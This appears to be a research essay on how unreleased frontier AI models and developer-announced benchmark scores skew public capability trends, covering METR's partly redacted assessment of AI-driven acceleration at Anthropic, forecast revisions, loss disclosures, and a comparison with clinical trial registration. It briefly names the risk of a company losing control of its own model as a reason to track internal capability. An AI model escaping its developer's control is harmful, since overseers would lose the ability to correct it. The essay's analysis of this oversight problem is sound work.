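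This selection also biases estimates of the lag, because most models with known lags are ones their developers were comfortable releasing. If those models took two months and the strongest take eight, correcting the trend with the two-month figure adds back only 2.3 of the 9.3 missing points. The usual statistical methods don't help, because they assume that a delay's length doesn't depend on when it began, which is false if lags rise with capability and capability rises over time.

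Developers sometimes hold a model back because of a single skill, as with Claude Mythos Preview and cybersecurity. The public record may therefore be further behind in that field than in, say, mathematics, and an index that combines many benchmarks would hide the difference.

Companies presumably also shelve models that turn out worse than they had hoped. Leaving these out doesn't affect a frontier trend, which depends only on the best model at each date, but it does distort estimates of how much capability a given amount of computing produces. Estimates based on public models miss the ones that used a lot of computing and performed poorly.

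### Announced scores that the public can't reproduce

Scores that developers announce can cause the opposite error, making the public record show a higher capability than people can use. A developer can test a model with more computing power than any customer will get, test it with better software around it, or run a test many times and announce the best result.

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by Epoch AI. Fortune (2025) reported a score of just over 25%, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and Epoch AI ran its own test. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored closer to 10%.

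Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* offers three possible explanations for the difference between OpenAI's result and Epoch AI's. OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. It may also have let the model use more computing power on each problem. Finally, OpenAI's result came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each factor contributed.

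OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark and had access to much of it. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and that when it did so, around the o3 announcement, it didn't explain who owned the data or who could see it. This is a good reason for caution about the 25%, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems.

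A second benchmark gives a better comparison because the same outside group tested both versions. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of reasoning puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. The December preview of o3 scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% without the limit. The released o3 scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview and that customers would not get the same amount of computing power. OpenAI also said that the preview had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, which may explain some of the drop.

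OpenAI probably did have a system that could score 25%, so the figure is useful evidence of its internal capability in December 2024, but it was far too high as a measure of the product that customers got in April. Measuring o3's release lag as the 117 days between announcement and release also means treating the two models as the same, which they weren't. The public waited longer for a model that could match the December score, though probably no more than eleven months, because Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and scored 38% in Epoch AI's test. That comparison is imperfect, since Epoch AI had just allowed models to use ten times as much text on each problem.

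Similar problems continued in September 2026, when OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra. According to Fortune (2026), the model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 98.6% in the draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post. ARC Prize's independent test gave 99.9%, but only with a particularly powerful setup. A score that OpenAI listed for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours and was 83% the next day. OpenAI said that it always checks results before publication and that changes between draft and final version are normal.

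If inflated scores raise the public record by b points, the total error in the earlier formula becomes b − rL, so the two biases partly cancel. A constant b does not change the trend's slope, but if developers spend more on each successive launch, b grows and the trend looks too steep.

Missing models probably distort the ECI more than inflated scores do. Inflated scores can enter the index only through benchmarks for which Epoch AI relies on developers' own reports, while the release lag affects every point on the trend line. Inflated scores are the greater risk for someone who follows AI through launch announcements, particularly if they compare an announced score with an independent one for the previous model.

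Changes to a benchmark can also break a trend. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Scores from before and after that update aren't directly comparable, nor are scores from before and after the tenfold increase in the text limit.

### Possible corrections and the data they need

The most direct correction is to plot each model at the date its developer finished it. Changes in the lag between completion and release then no longer affect the slope. This requires a completion date for every model, which developers rarely publish. It also requires an agreed definition of "finished", such as the first day staff could use the model. The first version staff use may be weaker than the one the public eventually tests, or stronger, as with the o3 preview, so plotting the released model's score at the earlier date would be wrong.

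Dating models by when they were completed also leaves the end of the trend line blank. If every model is released four months after completion, the models released by June show internal capability only up to February. *Practical considerations for measuring the effective reproductive number, Rt* describes the same problem in epidemics, where moving each case back to its likely date of infection leaves a gap at the end of the series. The simplest remedy it gives is to drop the latest estimates or mark them as unreliable. A capability tracker could do this without new data by shading the last few months of its chart.

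Epidemiologists also estimate the cases that have not yet been reported, which they call nowcasting. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains a simple version. If a health agency has 4 reports of cases from a particular day, and past experience suggests that 40% of reports have arrived by now, it should expect 10 in total. To estimate that percentage, the agency needs to know when each past case happened and when its report arrived. For AI models, the equivalent dates would be completion and release.

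Nowcasting works poorly for frontier models. It estimates the number of cases, but a tracker needs the capability of the best model. If six models are missing, that number doesn't show whether they are better than the four already released. Nowcasting also assumes that delays follow the same pattern over time, but changes in the delay are what distort the slope of the trend. *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay*, on HIV surveillance in Europe, explains that analysts can't estimate arbitrary changes in the delay from the data alone and must add assumptions. There are also very few frontier models. Epoch AI's trend line is based on 13, whereas *Nowcasting officially reported highly pathogenic avian influenza outbreak counts* (Xiang and Zhu, 2026) drew on a database of 46,860 bird flu outbreaks.

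Even with that much data, nowcasting applies only to late reports. Xiang and Zhu ran a simulation in which a quarter of outbreaks never reached the authorities, and note that no method could recover these from the database. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) explains that a high reporting rate with few true cases produces the same record as a low rate with many. Outside information about the reporting rate can distinguish the two. For AI, that information could be as simple as a few companies stating how many of their finished models they had released.

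Until such data exist, a range is better than a single corrected figure. The lower limit is the capability of the best released model, since the company that built it can also use it internally. The upper limit depends on the longest plausible lag and the fastest plausible pace. With the estimated lag of two to six months and a pace of 14 points a year, the best internal model is between 2.3 and 7 points above the best public one. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, its time horizon is between 1.5 and 3.3 times that of the best public model.

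The same reasoning limits how far the true slope can differ from the public one. Suppose the public line rises by 14 points a year, and the lag stays between two and six months but may have moved from one end of that range to the other. Over one year, the true internal rate could be anywhere from 10.5 to 21 points a year. Over the 21 months of Epoch AI's line, the range narrows to between about 12 and 17. A changing lag therefore distorts long trends fairly little as long as it stays within limits, but a change in release habits could entirely explain an apparent speed-up or slowdown over a few months.

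If a company never releases its best models, release dates can't set an upper limit on the lag. Someone would have to examine the models inside the company, as METR did at four companies in early 2026. An evaluator with regular access of that kind could publish an upper limit on the gap without revealing any model's score.

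## How forecasts changed when inside evidence was published

In autumn 2026, outsiders got an unusual amount of information from inside AI companies. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, OpenAI published measurements of its own models on 22 November, and Anthropic responded with similar figures on 4 December. Some forecasters had put dates and probabilities on record in August, so their forecasts from before and after these disclosures can be compared.

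### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

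Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

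The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. A third possibility is that Anthropic did speed up more than its rivals. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guessed that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while the upper end of Epoch AI's index depends more on mathematics. A rise in AECI may therefore be partly a rise in coding skill.

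METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

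Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and used it on most of METR's best evidence. METR published a table of what it had seen but couldn't describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. One of METR's most worrying findings was that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), but readers can't see the analysis behind it. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive.

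Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions, which gives it some reason to be gentle with the companies it assesses.

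### What the unreleased models added

For unreleased models, METR used the date when most of Anthropic's staff got access. This is close to the correction suggested above for release lags, and it makes it possible to roughly compare the trend with and without the unreleased models.

Including the newer internal models changed the estimated acceleration surprisingly little. Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in a system card, and Mowshowitz says that adding those models raised it to 1.9. The increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

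The internal models were more useful for deciding what kind of acceleration had occurred. With only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The newer internal models kept improving at the faster rate, so a jump alone is unlikely to explain the acceleration. dprkay thinks a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data quite well, so the sustained part of the acceleration may be smaller than METR's headline figure.

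Forecasts depend heavily on whether capabilities jumped once or began growing faster. dprkay gives the new AECI trend as 29 points a year, which implies that the old trend was about 15. At the old rate, a one-time jump of five points brings every later milestone forward by four months. Doubling the rate halves the wait for every milestone, so one that was four years away arrives two years early.

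### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in 2025. Its researchers had repeatedly found that real progress was slower than in the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. On 16 August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated 70–90%.

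In that August update, they also forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. The next milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

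Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November, five days after METR's report. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Even Kokotajlo's median had moved by about a year. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They had several reasons for the change, but called METR's report the biggest.

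They calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. (If total progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of that on a multiplicative scale, the AI part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. By this measure, AI progress had gone from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to five months ahead of it.

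This looks like strong evidence that outsiders had been missing something important, but the 4% depends on METR's central estimates being correct. With the same 80% share, METR's low figure of 1.3 gives a speed-up due to AI of only 1.2, and its high figure of 3 gives 2.4. Ryan Greenblatt, a forecaster at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. That forecast now looks too low, but METR's report doesn't quite rule it out.

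The group used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates.

| Method | Predicted date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the gain in research speed per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
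| Extending the share of Anthropic's research work that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring because they draw heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic. If its figures are misleading, several of the forecasts will be wrong in the same direction. The full model's date also moved later when the group required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth.

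The researchers couldn't say with confidence why their August model had been wrong. Changes to a model can matter at least as much as new facts. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's median date for full coding automation shifted by three to five years when it revised its method in 2025, mainly because of how it modelled the automation of AI research. New evidence had a smaller effect.

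### Why earlier clues had less effect

METR's report surprised many people, although Anthropic had published hints of a large speed-up for months. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive on average. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said that such a gain, if real, would radically shorten the author's timelines, but asked for basic details such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about an earlier Anthropic survey, finding that the small sample and question wording made the results weak evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

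Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This result assumes the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Mowshowitz points out that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

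So the forecasters had the company's own numbers but good reasons to discount them. They changed their forecasts after METR's report partly because people they trusted had seen the underlying data and reached a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz, who had believed the earlier hints, made only minor changes to his.

Some of the odder figures also began to make more sense. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would require a speedup of roughly that size.

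The argument assumes that progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If the two normally contribute equally and compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, the rate of improvement depends on the square root of researchers' work, so tripling that rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra's range at this stage of the argument is 4 to 9 times as much work, which she raises to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

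This makes the 12-fold figure plausible but doesn't confirm METR's estimate, because the calculation assumes that progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. She also notes that Anthropic's redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. The AI Futures Project's calculation uses both the slope of the AECI chart and the 80% figure. Outsiders can redraw the chart and dispute its slope, but they can't examine the 80% figure in the same way.

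This evidence matters for more than forecasting, because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, and METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by July.

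### OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss data

OpenAI's disclosure was about pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The loss is the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

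*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record on this measure. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepted that this would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before that date and 14% a year after it. OpenAI also included an unreleased model, which METR left out of its calculation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes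 a further gap between GPT-6.2 and that model. This comparison gives a rare direct view of the visibility gap, though only on one measure.

METR's chart uses release dates, but changes in release lag can't explain the break. By the formula given earlier, the lag would have had to shrink by about six months every month. At that rate, even a seven-month lag would have reached zero in five weeks.

A more likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president had described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming together. If so, the steep part of the line shows OpenAI clearing a backlog, and extending it far into the future would be a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the graph's shape might come from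 how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test sample was small.

Loss can also be a poor guide to what people can do with a model. It barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, while public benchmarks showed rapid progress. Most of that progress came after pretraining, from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores 22 points apart. Someone with access only to OpenAI's secret loss data in 2025 would have thought progress had almost stopped, and would have made worse forecasts than someone reading Epoch AI's public charts.

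In 2026 the two kinds of evidence diverged in the opposite direction. The loss broke sharply from its trend, but the ECI and a similar index from METR did not. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as long written reasoning, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

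In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI with Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as a limit on development, partly because it doesn't capture anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Each company's curve can show whether that company is speeding up, but the curves' levels are hard to compare because the test data differ and the models divide text into tokens differently.

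The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin strongly suspected, without inside knowledge, that METR's redacted report contained this kind of data on Anthropic's models. If he was right, Anthropic withheld a type of evidence on 5 November and published some of it 29 days later, after a competitor had published first. The commercial harm from disclosure may depend heavily on whether rivals disclose too.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

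Google DeepMind's account was quite different from Anthropic's. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

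This is useful evidence against assuming that every leading company has accelerated like Anthropic. It would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. But no outside evaluator checked Google's index as METR checked Anthropic's data, and an index with a different mix of tasks could rise steadily while coding ability accelerated. Google's position may also have changed since the October report. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) describes an interview only a few weeks later in which Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

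Not all public tests show acceleration either. Epoch AI looked for the speed-up that began in 2024 in an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks, and found none. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on work under such limits. Part of the acceleration elsewhere may therefore reflect what developers chose to train for.

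### How much past error came from hidden models

If hidden models were the main reason for bad forecasts, people inside AI companies should have done much better than everyone else. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found something like this pattern. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that their predictions for the next six months usually came true within six to eighteen months.

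The leaders had seen unreleased models, which may well have helped their forecasts. But people who expect fast progress are also more likely to run AI companies, and their forecasts would have looked good in this period even without that access. Seeing models a few months early should also have made the leaders better at predicting the next release, yet some of their predictions came true a year late.

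Todd's own forecasts are a better way to separate the causes. In March 2025, Todd estimated that if trends continued, AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% in November 2025, thirteen months before Todd's date, and models reached 94% by September 2026. Changes to the test make this comparison approximate, but a hidden lead of two to six months could explain less than half of a thirteen-month error. Little was hidden in this case anyway, because OpenAI had announced o3's score of 25% three months before Todd wrote, so the main mistake was to expect too little progress from a public starting point.

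Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Customers were paying mainly for released models, so unreleased models can't explain much of the error.

Most of the error in these forecasts therefore seems to have come from misjudging public trends. Hidden evidence probably matters more for the questions forecasters asked in late 2026, because these increasingly concern what AI does inside the companies. For example, a benchmark on released models can't show how much of Anthropic's research is done by AI.

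### When a capability exists and when the public can use it

A forecast of when AI will reach some level of capability can refer to the date when a company first has such a model or the date when the public can use one. Inside evidence can move forecasts of these two dates in opposite directions.

Suppose the level is 14 ECI points above today's best public model, and the best internal model is already 4.7 points ahead, a four-month lead at the old rate of 14 points a year. The table shows what happens if internal progress doubles to 28 points a year, with the release lag either staying at four months or growing to a year.

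| Internal progress | Release lag for the new model | Capability exists | Public can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 4 months | In 8 months | In 12 months |
| 28 points a year | 4 months | In 4 months | In 8 months |
| 28 points a year | 12 months | In 4 months | In 16 months |

In the last row, the capability arrives four months sooner than in the first, but the public waits four months longer. A forecaster who learned only that internal progress had doubled would be right to expect the capability sooner, but could be badly wrong about when the public would get it. METR's assessment is mostly evidence about when the capability arrives. The public release date also depends on safety work, competition and computing costs, which could all change before release.

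Which date matters depends on what the forecast is for. A business deciding when to retrain its staff needs the date a capability becomes public. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research, or about a company losing control of its own model, needs the date the capability first exists, because the danger begins then. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher concerns the second date, because it defines such a researcher by what a company would choose to do without rather than what customers can buy.

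Anyone can score a forecast about released models by testing the models. If a company had a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027 and said nothing until the following spring, forecasters who had predicted that date would not know for months that they were right, and could easily revise their dates in the wrong direction. To score a forecast about unreleased models properly, someone with access would have to record when the company's staff first had the model and what it could do then.

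## What trial registration requires and how many sponsors comply

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the drug's trials, including those never published in a journal. The FDA's files can therefore show how much doctors miss when they rely on published articles. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 studies of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and searched for matching articles.

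| FDA's verdict on the study | Studies | Published in line with that verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles covered 51 studies, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA counted 38 positive studies out of 74 (51%). Turner and colleagues compared the articles with the full data and found that the articles exaggerated how well the drugs worked by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

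The researchers couldn't tell whether sponsors had failed to submit the 22 missing studies or journal editors had rejected them. A public register of results helps in either case, because a sponsor can post results there without an editor's agreement. It helps less with the 11 studies that authors presented too favourably, because someone has to compare each article with the original plan to catch them.

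### From a voluntary list to a legal duty

The United States had a public trial register well before Turner and colleagues published their study. According to HealthDay, a 1997 law required sponsors to register drug trials for "serious or life-threatening conditions", and the government launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 as a result. Registering other trials was voluntary.

In 2005, medical journals put much more pressure on sponsors to register their trials. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if it was on a public register by the time the first patient enrolled. Researchers call this prospective registration. The rule applied to trials that started enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had until 13 September to register.

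The editors had no legal power and spoke only for their own journals, but researchers badly wanted to publish in them. HealthDay reports that the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73%, from 13,153 on 20 May to 22,714 on 11 October. Part of this increase was a one-off, because sponsors had a backlog of ongoing trials to register before the September deadline.

Some industry entries gave only a nonspecific name for the treatment being tested, and these came from four drug companies. ICMJE (2005) warned that its editors would consider an entry inadequate if it had missing fields or "uninformative terminology", and the share of these vague industry entries fell over the same months.

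Sponsors had also worried that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition. In a review of the policy about two years later, reproduced in BioSpace's *Clinical Trial Registration*, the editors recalled this "angst" and called the eventual response overwhelming. They were judging their own policy, but the registration numbers support their assessment. AI companies have similar commercial worries about disclosure, and the experience in medicine suggests that such worries needn't stop companies from registering when their competitors must too.

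A sponsor could register a trial, never write it up, and still comply with the journals' rule. Editors can refuse an article, but they can't do much to make a company submit one.

In 2007, Congress passed the FDA Amendments Act, which required sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov. The site began accepting results in 2008, but for years people disagreed about which trials the law covered. The government proposed detailed regulations in 2015 and published them in late 2016. This "Final Rule" took effect on 18 January 2017, and the first results under it were due in January 2018.

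### What the Final Rule requires

The rule covers "applicable clinical trials", meaning those that have some connection to the United States and in which researchers assign patients to an FDA-regulated drug, biological product or medical device. It excludes phase 1 trials, which are usually small early tests of safety, and early feasibility studies of devices. It also excludes observational studies, where researchers record what happens to patients without assigning a treatment. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* notes that most of the more than 500,000 studies on the site in July 2024 fell outside the law.

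Every covered trial has one responsible party, usually the sponsor, though the sponsor can designate the lead researcher instead. The entry gives the trial a permanent number and records who is running it, what treatment it tests, how many people it should enrol and when it should end. It also names the primary outcome, the result chosen in advance as the main test of the treatment. The site keeps a history of later changes.

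The law requires the responsible party to register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. This is slightly looser than the journals' rule, since a trial can lawfully run for three weeks before anyone outside knows about it.

Results are due 12 months after the "primary completion date", when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome from the last patient. If that happens on 1 March 2025, the results are due by 1 March 2026, even if the researchers follow the patients for another five years. The sponsor submits the results as tables, and staff at the National Library of Medicine, which runs the site, check their quality before posting them.

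A sponsor can get more time by applying for a certificate of delay. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, explain that these certificates are for products or new uses that the FDA hasn't yet approved, and for exceptional circumstances. In September 2019, 666 (about 14%) of the 4,875 covered trials past the one-year mark had a certificate. This is a substantial concession to commercial secrecy, but the register still shows that the trial exists and that its results are late for a permitted reason.

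The FDA begins enforcement with a pre-notice, a warning that asks the responsible party to fix the problem voluntarily. If that doesn't work, it can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, which gives the recipient 30 days to act before it risks a fine. McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a law firm's summary, puts the maximum fine at $10,000 for all the violations in a single proceeding and adds that the government can withhold federal grants. A sponsor that still doesn't report can owe up to another $10,000 a day. Inflation adjustments had raised that daily maximum to $12,103 by the time DeVito and colleagues wrote.

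The law also makes sponsors responsible for the accuracy of their own entries. If a trial looks overdue because its sponsor forgot to correct the completion date, the sponsor is still in breach. Outsiders can therefore check compliance using only the public register, with one exception. Whether the law applies sometimes depends on whether a trial is part of an application to sell a new drug, which ClinicalTrials.gov does not disclose. DeVito and colleagues left out trials for which they needed that information.

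The European Commission's broader rule requires sponsors to post results for all trials on the EU Clinical Trials Register within 12 months of completion. The register covers trials of medicines conducted in Europe since 2004. The Commission set 21 December 2016 as the final date for compliance.

### How many trials report their results

To calculate a compliance rate, researchers need to know which trials had to report results. That was difficult to determine before the Final Rule. In *Compliance with results reporting at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Anderson, Chiswell and colleagues (2015) used an algorithm to find 13,327 trials that the 2007 Act very probably covered and that had ended between January 2008 and August 2012. They then counted how many of these trials had posted results by September 2013.

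DeVito and colleagues could be more exact, because the Final Rule tied its definitions to particular fields in the register. They downloaded all 316,342 records on 16 September 2019 and found 4,209 covered trials whose results were due, not counting those with a certificate of delay. They counted a trial as on time if its sponsor had submitted the results within a year, even if staff were still checking them.

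*Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) identified 7,274 trials that were due to report results, out of 11,531 that sponsors had marked as completed. In the newest official US count, announced in spring 2026, the FDA found that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be required to report results had posted none.

| Source | Trials that owed results | Reported on time | Reported at any time |
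|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, US | 13,327 | 13.4% | 38.3% |
| Goldacre and colleagues, EU | 7,274 | – | 49.5% |
| DeVito and colleagues, US | 4,209 | 40.9% | 63.8% |
| FDA, US | Not stated | – | 70.4% |

Some of the steady improvement that the US figures seem to show comes from better counting. Anderson and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 45% of the industry-funded trials didn't owe results after all, compared with 6% of those funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Few trial sponsors meet data reporting deadlines* (2015) gives the on-time rate for industry as 17%. The true rate would have been 31% at most, if all the on-time trials were among the 55% that owed results. That is still below the 40.9% for all sponsors in 2019, so there was probably some real improvement.

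The FDA's figure is harder to use because, as the law firm King & Spalding points out, the FDA didn't give the period it examined or the mix of drugs and devices. DeVito and colleagues' figures imply that 36.2% of trials had no results in 2019. The FDA's lower figure of 29.6% may mean that sponsors have become more reliable, or that the FDA included more old trials, whose sponsors had had longer to report results.

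Many late results are only slightly late. In 2019, the median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days over the limit. For a doctor choosing a treatment, results that arrive two months late are far better than none, so the share of trials reported at any time is the better measure of how much evidence is missing. 1,523 trials still had no reported results, although some had only just become overdue and their sponsors may have reported soon afterwards.

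Results can be late even for drugs that reach the market. In *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, Robert Kaplan (2026) examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that their results took more than a year to appear on average. A few very late studies may have raised that average, though, and some sponsors may have had certificates of delay.

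DeVito and colleagues found that, with other characteristics held equal, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for industry sponsors as for universities, hospitals and other non-government sponsors. Trials sponsored by the US government did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. Industry sponsors were also more likely to report in Europe.

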